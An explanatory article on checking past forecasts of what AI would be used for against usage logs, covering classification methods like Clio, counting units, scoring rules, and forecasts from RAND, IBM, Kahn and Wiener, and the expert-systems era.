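# How well past forecasts anticipated what AI systems would be used for

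## How a forecast of use is checked against usage data

Since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, researchers, companies and futurists have predicted that computers would translate languages, give expert advice, run household robots, drive cars, hold conversations, write programs and keep people company. For most of that time, people could check these predictions only against anecdotes or sales figures, because nobody had a record of what large numbers of people did with AI systems. That changed once hundreds of millions of people began typing requests into chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that run these assistants keep logs, and since late 2024 several have published statistics drawn from them.

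A forecast of use is a prediction of what people will do with an AI system, whereas a capability forecast is about what the system will be able to do, and when. Forecasters often make both together, so a fair check has to start by separating them.

### Four claims in one sentence

The forecast "computers will give legal advice" could mean that a program will be able to answer legal questions correctly, that some company will sell such a program, that many people will consult it, or that legal advice will be what people mainly use AI for. These are claims about capability, product, adoption and dominant use. Checking them requires, respectively, an exam for the program, a price list, a survey of the population, and a count of everything people do with AI.

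The claim about dominant use is by far the hardest to get right, because only one use can be dominant at a time. A usage share is the part of all recorded use that goes to one purpose, counted in a stated unit such as people, messages or money, and the dominant use is the purpose with the largest share. A forecaster who predicted that each of ten uses would be dominant could be right about capability, product and adoption for all ten and still be wrong about dominance for at least nine.

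Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, compared Anthropic's logs with earlier estimates of the work that language models could do, and concluded that technical feasibility alone may not predict where people adopt AI. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, ask researchers to keep task capability, adoption by workers, and use after adoption separate. They also point out that national surveys include people who do not use AI but are too small to measure particular tasks well, while company logs cover tasks in detail but contain no non-users. Surveys are therefore the data for checking forecasts of adoption, and logs are mostly the data for checking forecasts of dominant use.

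### From conversations to percentages

Usage studies all work in roughly the same way. Researchers sample conversations, have a language model label each one, match the labels to a list of activities, and publish the share under each activity. People mostly don't read the conversations, to protect privacy and because there are so many.

Anthropic's tool for this is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model summarises each conversation, under instructions to leave out private information. Software then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm groups summaries whose embeddings are close. The model titles each group after reading a sample from it, and sorts the groups under broader headings. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a final pass removes any whose description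 contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, so Clio may be somewhat less accurate on them.

Clio can identify uses without a list written in advance, which makes it unusually useful for checking forecasts. For example, it found a group of people who wanted their dreams interpreted, a use that a fixed list would miss unless its author had thought of it.

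For questions about work, though, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do rely on a fixed list, which each uses differently. The list comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which describes jobs through nearly 20,000 tasks and groups these into 332 broader work activities, such as editing documents or diagnosing equipment problems.

Handa and colleagues used the full list of tasks, which was too long for Claude to process at once, so they arranged it as a tree with 12 headings at the top, 474 in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. Claude first judged whether a conversation might involve an occupational task. If so, it chose the best heading at each level until it reached a single task. Human reviewers checked 150 of these placements and accepted 95.3% at the top level and 86% at the bottom.

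OpenAI documents a simpler routine in version 1.0 of Signals, its regular release of ChatGPT statistics. Software removes personal details from each message, and a model then assigns the message one of 24 topics and, separately, one of the 332 activities. Before publishing the totals, OpenAI adds a little random noise so that they reveal almost nothing about any single message.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) classify each conversation by both the user's goal and the AI's action. If someone asks how to mend a tap, the user's goal is a repair and the AI's action is an explanation. Their model describes the two separately and then decides, for each of the 332 activities, whether it fits. On average, about three activities fitted the user's goal and six the AI's action, and in 40% of conversations the two sets did not overlap. Each conversation counts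 once for goals and once for actions, divided equally among the matching activities. Human checkers agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.51) and with the model a little less (0.40). Tomlinson and colleagues attribute this to blurred boundaries between activities, which often leave no clearly right answer.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
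| Sample | 1 million conversations from one week in December 2024 | 100,000 messages a month since July 2024 | About 100,000 conversations, January to September 2024 |
| Left out | Business customers | Business customers and under-18s | Users outside the United States |
| What receives a label | The conversation | The message, read in context | The user's goal and the AI's action |
| Work labels | One task out of nearly 20,000 | One activity out of 332 | Every activity that fits, out of 332 |

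The list of categories used to classify usage can hide what a forecaster predicted. A list of job tasks can make personal use look like work. Handa and colleagues report that personal meal planning is classified under dietitians' tasks and holiday planning under travel agents' tasks. Of the conversations that passed their screening, 23% were not work-related, so a high share for dietitians' tasks does not prove that dietitians use Claude. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) even classifies role-play under the occupational group for arts, design and entertainment.

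OpenAI's broad topics create a similar problem. OpenAI groups its 24 labels under seven published headings, so translation is counted under "Writing" rather than separately. "Self-expression" includes greetings, confessions of worry and requests for an AI girlfriend, so it cannot be used to check a forecast of companionship use, meaning talk with an AI system as a friend, partner or role-play character.

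### What counts as one use

Suppose an AI service has 100 users. Ninety of them chat, and each sends 10 messages of 200 tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The other ten use agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without a human prompt for each step. Each agent user runs 5 tasks of 20,000 tokens.

| Unit | Chat | Agents | Agents' share |
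|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Requests | 900 | 50 | 5% |
| Tokens | 180,000 | 1,000,000 | 85% |

All three percentages are correct, so a forecaster who called agents a niche and one who said agents would take over could both cite the same data as proof that they were right. In a similar real case, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported in June 2026 that about 17% of active users at organisations outside OpenAI used its agent, Codex, while Codex produced 63% of those organisations' output tokens.

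Counting requests can also mislead. In a report on usage in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explains that its coding agent splits a job into many smaller calls to the model, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks. If each agent task in the invented example made 40 calls, agents would account for 2,000 of 2,900 requests, or 69% instead of 5%. Counting messages has the opposite effect and gives too much weight to chat. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds, while the median coding-agent session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A count of messages would therefore give the same blog post 13 times as much weight if it were written in chat.

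Tokens measure how much work the model does, which is a poor guide to how much people care about the result. A typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation, and a typical app uses more than three times as many as that median, so a count by tokens gives one app about as much weight as fifteen explanations. Anthropic finds that token use tends to rise with the wage for the work, but with large exceptions. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

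Use can also be measured in money. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, counted AI products and estimated their market value. None of the 13,275 software applications in their catalogue were classed under physical activities, because it listed only digital products. When they added robots and measured by money instead, physical activities made up 12% of the estimated market value.

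The unit of counting does not always matter this much. Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead of conversations and got nearly the same ranking of occupations. But their data came from ordinary chat, where the amount of use varies little from person to person. When usage includes agents, a forecast of shares can hardly be checked unless it names its unit.

### Scoring the forecast

Say a forecaster predicts that writing will make up 20% of use, programming 50% and companionship 30%. The logs later show writing at 30%, programming at 10%, companionship at 5%, and 55% in categories the forecaster never listed. One natural score is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted share p and observed share o:

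distance = ½ × Σ |p − o| = ½ × (10 + 40 + 25 + 55) = 65 points

A score of 0 means the forecast was perfect, and 100 means it had no overlap with observed use. The sum is halved because every percentage point wrongly given to one category is missing from another, so the full sum would count it twice. The score is the number of percentage points that would have to move between categories to make the forecast match observed use.

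The other score is the part of observed use that falls in unlisted categories, here 55 points. It separates the error from missing some uses entirely from the error in estimating the shares of listed uses. Of the 65 points of distance, 55 come from uses the forecaster did not think of and 10 from underestimating writing. Better estimates of the balance between the three listed uses could not have brought the distance below 55 points.

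A forecaster can easily improve both scores without making a better forecast. Adding a category called "other" and assigning it 55% shrinks the distance but leaves more than half of what people do unspecified, so the scorer should treat "other" as unlisted. Using broad categories also shrinks the distance. In the example, merging writing and programming into one category lowers it from 65 to 55. Two forecasts can be compared only if they are scored on the same list of categories.

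The scorer can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was, even by accident. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, left the category "Others" out of most of its analyses. If the same category is left out of the invented data, the remaining shares rise to 67, 22 and 11 percent, the distance falls to 47 points, and the unlisted uses are no longer counted.

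Many forecasts are yes-or-no statements with a probability attached, and the usual measure for these is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Someone who gave an 80% chance that programming would be the dominant use by messages scores 0.04 if it was and 0.64 if it was not. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The weakness is that forecasters can score well by choosing easy questions, such as giving a 99% chance that people will still use AI to write emails next year.

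### Whose use, and which forecasts

Statistical adjustment cannot fully correct a usage log that covers only one company's customers. Yin and Ogut estimated how employment changed after ChatGPT's release in occupations with more exposure, meaning those where AI could do or speed up more of the work. When they measured exposure with Anthropic's business log instead of its consumer log and kept the method the same, the estimate changed sign. When they reweighted the logs to match the occupations of the US workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce. More conversations from the same customers would not have made the logs more representative. Reweighting by occupation also can't correct for differences within an occupation, and the programmers who use Claude may not be typical programmers.

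A forecast that programming would dominate will look more accurate against Claude's logs than against those of consumer ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that its figures exclude business accounts and Codex and so probably understate business and technical use. OpenRouter's categories are based on about 0.25% of prompts, from users who accepted a discount in return for sharing data. Public collections are skewed too. Of the two that Tamkin and colleagues examined, one was full of requests for image-generation prompts and the other had many users testing the models' limits. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against treating any single collection as generic "AI use". It is therefore sensible to score a forecast against several logs and report the range.

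Usage data also depend on when they are collected. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, according to Anthropic, and coursework falls when students are on holiday. Anthropic's first study of work tasks used a million conversations from the week before Christmas. People who tried a system and gave up also drop out of the logs, so the uses that remain may look more satisfying than they were.

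Scorers can also make mistakes, such as giving credit to a forecast too vague to be proved wrong. If someone had predicted in 1970 that computers would become "assistants to the mind", the prediction would fit a spelling checker, a search engine and a chat assistant equally well, and no usage data could show it was wrong. Before looking at any data, the scorer should write down what observation would make the forecast wrong, including the use, the users, the unit of measurement and the date. If no such observation exists, the forecast should get no credit.

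A forecaster's record can look better or worse than it was, depending on which predictions people remember. If a futurist makes 200 predictions, each with a one in twenty chance of coming true, about ten will come true by luck. An admirer might reprint only those ten, and a sceptic only the ten silliest, but neither selection shows how accurate the futurist was overall. Evaluators can avoid this by fixing the set of predictions before scoring it, for example by taking every prediction in a given book or every question in a Delphi study (a survey in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between).

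Older forecasters seldom gave percentages or probabilities, so the formulas apply to only a small part of the record. For the rest, the scorer has to decide from the wording which of the four claims the forecaster was making. A scorer who knows how things turned out is tempted to read a remark about capability as a prediction of dominant use only when the use became popular.

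## 1950–1973: Forecasts of translators, medical diagnosis and household robots

The founders of AI mostly predicted what computers would be able to do rather than what people would use them for. Forecasts of use came mainly from people and organizations with plans to make: a military think tank, a computer manufacturer and its customers, and a few researchers who wondered what products their field might produce.

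### Which work people would keep

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of those founders, said in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. The chess forecast came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody can really score the music forecast, because Simon did not say which critics had to accept the music, or how many.

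Both are capability forecasts, since few people needed a computer to win at chess for them. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. According to a history of the field that he quotes, the first researchers were interested in chess because they believed that the principles behind great chess would carry over to all other work that takes intelligence. On that view, a forecast about chess was also a forecast about translation, medicine and management. The view proved wrong, since Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else.

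Simon's 1960 forecast is much more useful, though people usually quote only its claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon argued that people would still have jobs, and said which ones. Simon based his argument on comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the work at which they give up least by not doing something else.

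Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or dig 3 metres of ditch through rubble, while a person can process 10 invoices or dig 2 metres. The machine is better at both tasks, but in the time it takes to dig a metre it could process about 33 invoices, compared with 5 for the person. As long as machines are scarce, a sensible employer will therefore use them for invoices and have people dig the ditch.

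Simon concluded that people would keep their greatest advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. They would also keep some problem solving that follows no set procedure, and services that depend on meeting face to face. His forecast of what machines would be able to do was wrong, since no machine in 1980 could do every kind of work a person could. His forecast of how they would be used was more accurate. By 1980 computers handled a great deal of payroll and invoicing, while people still drove earth-moving equipment.

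J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, also asked in 1960 how people and machines would divide work, but within a single task. In his "man-computer symbiosis", people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. By his estimate, that left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

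Licklider forecast how people would work with computers but said little about what they would use them for. His description fits much of today's work with chat assistants, but it also fits work with a spreadsheet or a search engine, so it deserves only modest credit. His more specific prediction, that only the human partner would suggest hypotheses and judge results, was partly wrong, because people now ask AI systems to do these things too.

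### RAND's panels and their dates

RAND, a think tank that did much of its work for the US Air Force, produced the first systematic list of expected uses with dates. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel had four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart, with an average of 14 or 15 replies per round.

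The science panel first named 49 inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. In the second round, each member estimated the probability that each item would happen in each of a series of time periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each member gave the item an even chance of happening, then took the panel's median. In later rounds, members who disagreed with the group gave their reasons, which were shared with the rest of the panel.

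The forecast dates were less reliable than they look. For drugs that change personality, the science panel's median date moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 in three rounds. Over those rounds, some panel members changed and Gordon and Helmer reworded the item, and they could not tell how much of the shift came from the wording.

The science panel's median forecast for automated language translators was 1972. The automation panel considered translation with correct grammar as a separate item and expected it a few years later. Two years after the RAND report, a US advisory committee concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for such projects.

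In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Donald Michie (1973) called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects". He blamed the assumption that a machine could translate without understanding the subject. His example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a sentence in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "they" advocated revolution instead, the word would refer to the women. Rules of grammar alone can't determine whether a translator into French should use *ils* or *elles*.

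AltaVista, an early search engine, put a free translator on the web in 1997, 25 years after the date the panel had forecast. Later, much better systems learned from huge collections of translated text rather than from the hand-built stores of knowledge that researchers of Michie's time had in mind. The panel correctly identified a use that people wanted but badly underestimated how hard it was.

In office work, the automation panel expected automation to displace 25% of the then-current workforce by 1975. Almost all its members considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. In the same year, Burck (1964) argued in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, published in *Fortune* magazine, that people would remember the computer for sustaining American economic growth and not for mass unemployment. Offices did automate, as the panel expected, but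 the number of clerical workers in the United States rose by several million between 1964 and 1975, so Burck's forecast was closer.

The panel's median forecast for automated interpretation of medical symptoms was 1985. Whether that came true depends on whether the panel meant capability or adoption, because the item did not specify who would use the system or how often. Programs could interpret electrocardiograms by the early 1970s, and hospitals used them routinely by 1985. But doctors did not usually enter a patient's symptoms into a computer for a diagnosis, and patients did not consult one themselves until the web made it easy.

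The median forecast for household robots was 1988, for an item that covered "widespread use of robot services" for collecting refuse, inspecting sewers and serving as "household slaves". The first home robot to sell in the millions was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot introduced in 2002. Gordon and Helmer themselves seem to have doubted that robots would reach the home so soon, because their own sketches of the future include "menial robot services" by 2000 but household robots only by 2100.

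Michie explains this error well. An amateur chess player can see that grandmaster chess is deep, but everyone is an expert at walking through a room or picking things up. People have practised these tasks since infancy and forgotten learning them, so they assume the tasks are simple. Simon had reached much the same conclusion about rough surroundings from economics four years before the RAND report, but the automation panel evidently did not share it.

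The panel expected automated highways and car autopilots to arrive after household robots, but no later than 2010. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed an "automatic chauffeur" in the essay *Computer Controlled Cars*. It would see the road through a television camera, without the buried cables of earlier schemes, and drive to a destination typed on a keyboard. The public could first hail a driverless taxi in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020.

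In RAND's retrospective on the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts language translators, grammar assistants and robots that replaced some workers among the predictions that came true. This is a fair assessment of whether the panels named real uses, but it leaves out the dates they predicted. Those dates would have mattered to a planner deciding in 1964 whether to keep training human translators.

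### Products and customers

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of the aerospace company Lockheed, with two colleagues from the Stanford Research Institute, asked AI specialists about products instead of breakthroughs. They drew up a list of hypothetical products and ran a Delphi study on when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. According to their illustrated account for engineers in IEEE Spectrum (1974), 41 experts took part and the starting list had 21 products.

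| Product | Prototype expected | What existed in 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification by voice, fingerprint or face | Late 1970s | Systems that could tell apart 50 to 100 faces, fingerprints or voices |
| Industrial robot with sight and touch | About 1980 | Robots that repeated fixed movements, such as spot welding |
| Order taker that answers by voice | About 1980 | Enough speech recognition for a catalogue of about 500 items |
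| Automatic diagnostician | About 1980 | Programs for particular conditions, each written from scratch |
| Universal game player | By 1980 | Champion-level checkers and club-level chess, in separate programs |
| Robot tutor | Early 1980s | Lessons in which students could ask unplanned questions |
| System that monitors information and draws conclusions | Early 1980s | Programs that linked facts which people had selected and entered |
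| Talking typewriter | Mid-1980s | Transcription of 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time |
| Computer-controlled artificial organs | Mid-1980s | Heart pacemakers that responded to feedback |

A separate workshop of engineers judged all nine feasible and likely to be available within 15 years, along with four others: an automated inquiry system, a model of a patient's body for medical monitoring, a weather analyst, and a machine that used an animal's eyes and brain.

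The list anticipated well what people would want. People now unlock phones with their faces, dictate messages and order goods by voice. The dates were mostly too early, although they were for prototypes, so a product that reached shops ten years after its first prototype would not contradict the forecast. Dragon Systems began selling a general dictation program for continuous speech in 1997. Firschein and colleagues had thought that talking typewriters might displace secretaries, but by 1997 this had largely happened already because word processors had led many managers to type their own letters.

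Firschein and colleagues knew that forecasters tend to overestimate the near future and underestimate the distant one. Answering all three rounds took their experts about five hours, and some who disliked the method replied half-heartedly. Specialists rated their expertise modestly while novices inflated theirs, so most ratings were close to "moderately expert" and the researchers could not give the best-informed answers more weight.

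IBM had meanwhile run a four-round Delphi study with GUIDE, an association of organisations that used IBM computers. The panel came from those organisations and from IBM. Kenneth Wylie explains in *Study of Advanced Applications*, a confidential IBM report of 1971, that the panel was to look at the future as a user would, ignoring technical limits. Members named 134 applications and examined 108 of them in full. This study comes nearer to a true forecast of use than any other of the period.

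The panel pictured terminals in more than one in a hundred homes in 1985. Families would get one for entertainment and news, then also use it for banking, lessons, shopping and working from home. Office workers would use terminals for editing, proofreading, filing and internal mail. A fifth of metropolitan areas would have stopped using cash and cheques. Factory robots would have human senses and dexterity, and some plants would run almost without people. Computers would do creative engineering design, write companies' strategic plans and propose scientific hypotheses.

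The forecasts were close on communication but not on judgement. The US Census Bureau found a computer in about 8% of American homes in 1984, well above the panel's figure, though most were not connected to anything. Shopping and banking from home spread with the web in the later 1990s. Office mail and text editing on computers became ordinary. No computer of 1985 could write a usable strategic plan or match the dexterity of a person's hands.

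Two features of the study probably drew its forecasts away from everyday uses. The panel had to leave out normal extensions of existing applications, which ruled out the safest forecast, that businesses would do more of what they already did with computers. It also gave some of its highest ratings for value to applications that dealt with social problems, including six that concerned pollution, and experts' views of what is valuable can easily influence their judgment of what is likely. Gordon and Helmer had seen something similar in 1964, when the automation panel rated ten remedies for unemployment and tended to rate the more desirable ones as more probable.

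### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, is easier to score fairly because it contains a fixed list of 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently score every item.

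Judges rated each of Kahn and Wiener's 100 predictions from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant "just wrong", and a 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 predictions averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The four best-rated included cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers", and the four worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

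Albright sorted the items into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. Albright attributes this to a sustained trend in computing. Machines grew more capable and cheaper every year, and lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

The 80% figure is less encouraging for forecasts of AI use than it sounds. "Pervasive business use of computers" leaves out what businesses would use them for. The deadline of 2000 was also generous. A 1967 prediction of free machine translation by that year would have been right, whereas RAND's panel expected translators by 1972 and was wrong by a quarter of a century.

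Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. Muehlhauser notes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They called the innovations on a second, "less likely" list even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is five to one in favour, or 83%, so items on the main list should have been more likely than that. Had they given every item on the main list 90% and seen 45% come true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every item 50%. Muehlhauser adds that many items were ambiguous, and that nobody can say how hard the list was without rival forecasts from 1967.

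The economist John Kay, looking back at the same forecasts, observes that automated grocery and department stores became technically feasible but people did not want them. Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* that Americans of that period predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. Forecasts of use fall somewhere between the two, because use depends on what people choose to do with a machine.

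### Uses missing from the lists

The forecasters named many of the right uses. The RAND, Firschein and IBM studies all included teaching and looking up information. RAND's panels expected automated libraries, legal searches and a central store of data with wide public access. Translation, diagnosis, dictation and driving all became real uses, most of them decades later than forecast.

Forecasters partly anticipated the use of AI for companionship. Firschein and colleagues warned in IEEE Spectrum that some of the coming machines might supply "social conversation" and "companionship", and that people might then spend less time with one another. ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation, had existed since 1966. But they raised companionship as a possible side effect. None of the products they described was a companion, and they did not predict when machines would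 be used this way.

The clearest omission is writing computer programs, which appears nowhere among RAND's 56 items on science and automation, the 13 products in IEEE Spectrum or Wylie's overview of 1985. The idea certainly existed, since Michie mentions research on automatic program-writing as a matter of course. Perhaps the forecasters saw programming as the way to build the other products, not as something a customer would ask for. Writing ordinary prose is missing too. IBM's panel expected computers to hyphenate and proofread letters, but expected people to write them.

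None of the forecasters described a single program that people would use for all these tasks. They pictured a translator, a tutor and a diagnostician as separate machines. IBM's home terminal put many services on one screen, but different companies were to supply them. RAND's automation panel came closest with its forecast of a machine that would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. Gordon and Helmer included this machine in their picture of the year 2000. The panel defined it by its test score and did not say what people would use it for.

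## 1975–1995: Expert systems as the expected main use

In the 1970s many AI researchers turned from general problem-solving to expert systems, programs that give advice in one specialty by applying if-then rules collected from human specialists. For about a decade, governments, companies and market analysts expected these programs to be the main use of AI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products of this kind, not human-level AI. Most forecasts from the period were therefore about what AI would be used for.

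### A chain of rules

Suppose a computer manufacturer wants a program that completes customers' orders, and a specialist supplies three rules (invented here, but close to real ones):

1. If the order has a disk drive and no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.

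A customer orders a disk drive and a processor, in a cabinet with no room left. The program compares these facts with the "if" part of every rule. Only rule 1 fits, so the program adds a controller. The order now has a controller without a slot, and the cabinet is full, so rule 3 fits and the program adds a second cabinet. Now rule 2 fits, so the program puts the controller in the new cabinet. After that no rule fits, so the program stops. If someone asks why the order has a second cabinet, the program can print the rules it used.

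Nobody had to write down the sequence of steps. In principle a specialist could add a fourth rule without changing the other three, which was a large part of the method's appeal. Some systems worked backward from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would establish it and prompting the user for the facts those rules needed.

### MYCIN and R1

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, worked backwards in this way. A doctor answered its questions about a patient with a serious infection, and it recommended antibiotics. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case received ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, one from the doctors who had treated the patient, five from Stanford specialists in infectious disease and three from less senior people. Eight outside specialists then judged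 all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them.

The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for a medical student. The best specialist scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the test shows that MYCIN was about as good as a specialist but not that it was better. MYCIN also worked from written summaries, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided which facts mattered.

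MYCIN's performance was impressive, but hospitals never adopted it for routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described it as running only in a research setting. A consultation could take half an hour of typing. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible.

R1, later called XCON, did a more routine job and was much more successful. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so nearly every order was different, and staff called technical editors had to check that the parts would work together. After Digital had failed to automate this with ordinary programs, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based one. A typical order had about 90 components, and R1 applied an average of 1,056 rules to configure it (McDermott, 1980, *R1*).

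R1's history shows how a test can mislead people about how a system will perform in use. In late 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital's staff then expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that from May to December 1980 the factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, wrong input, and mistaken complaints. The first three groups, which were faults in R1's own rules and data, would then have affected roughly 24% of orders, the same rate as 12 mistakes in 50 orders. McDermott and an engineer at Digital had corrected those 12 mistakes, but new orders kept involving situations that R1 had no rules for.

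Factory staff also objected to R1 adding missing parts to incomplete orders, a problem that no accuracy test would have found. Adding these parts was one of the main reasons for building R1, but when an order was incomplete, staff assembled what they could and telephoned the customer. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and R1's diagrams were useless for those until McDermott's group changed the program to leave out the added parts.

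With these repairs, R1 became a success. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. The better-known estimate, which Muehlhauser takes from a standard AI textbook, is $40 million. The gap suggests that both figures are rough guesses.

### Knowledge for sale

In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of the field, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge would become a product to sell, like food or oil, and the new wealth of nations. They expected computers to hold specialists' knowledge and reason with it for anyone who needed an answer.

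Their title refers to a Japanese government project. Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, describes how Japan announced it in October 1981 at a Tokyo conference with about 90 invited foreign scientists. Japan planned to spend ten years building computers that would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Other governments took the forecast seriously enough to spend money on it. The United States set up a research consortium and a large military programme, Strategic Computing, and Britain restored AI funding that it had cut in the 1970s.

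Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, made a more careful forecast in a paper in *Papers for Task Force Meeting on Future and Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Trappl and Vasko, 1983). She expected expert systems to "multiply enormously" within ten years. She thought programs that gave medical, legal and financial advice might let nurses and family doctors do some of a specialist's work, lower the status of lawyers, and make the public less dependent on human experts. She also warned that replacing professional advice with programs would be dangerous if the programs were inadequate or people did not understand them.

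Market analysts put numbers on the expectation. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) predicted that spending on AI software and services would rise from $115 million in 1985 to $885 million in 1990:

| | 1985 | 1990 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | $55 million | $455 million |
| Tools and languages for building them | $20 million | $230 million |
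| Systems that accept questions in ordinary language | $40 million | $200 million |

In 1985, INPUT forecast that expert systems and the tools for them would make up 77% of an AI market that excluded robots, computer vision and most hardware. Few other forecasts of the period came as close to naming a dominant use with a measurable quantity and a date. The next year, INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence* (1986) predicted that the market for AI software and services in France, Italy, Britain and West Germany would grow tenfold in five years, or about 58% a year, to exceed $800 million by 1991. INPUT based this partly on how many governments and large companies had invested in AI, reasoning that either AI had a serious commercial future or they had all "got it wrong and wasted a lot of money".

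### Systems in use

By 1988, according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, Digital had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and saved about $10 million a year. Nearly every large American company had an AI group. The same textbook puts the whole AI industry at billions of dollars in 1988. This figure can't be used to judge whether the lower totals in INPUT's 1985 forecast were right, because it includes robots, vision systems and hardware, which INPUT mostly excluded.

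Boden's prediction that expert systems would multiply had come true, but the number of systems is a poor measure of how much people used them. DuPont saved about $100,000 a year for each system in use, so at the higher estimate R1 alone saved as much as 400 of DuPont's systems. Rosenberg lists programs from a 1988 conference for assigning airline gates, managing pension funds, maintaining roads and advising anaesthetists, among others, but a conference paper is evidence only that somebody built a system, not that anyone consulted it a year later.

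Several insiders had worried about this gap between building systems and using them. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale University chaired a panel at the main American AI conference, and *AI Magazine* printed the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott described a worst case for the next five years, though he thought even a milder version unlikely. Strategic Computing's driverless vehicles would fail, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, every start-up would close, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". Some people were already calling this scenario an "AI winter".

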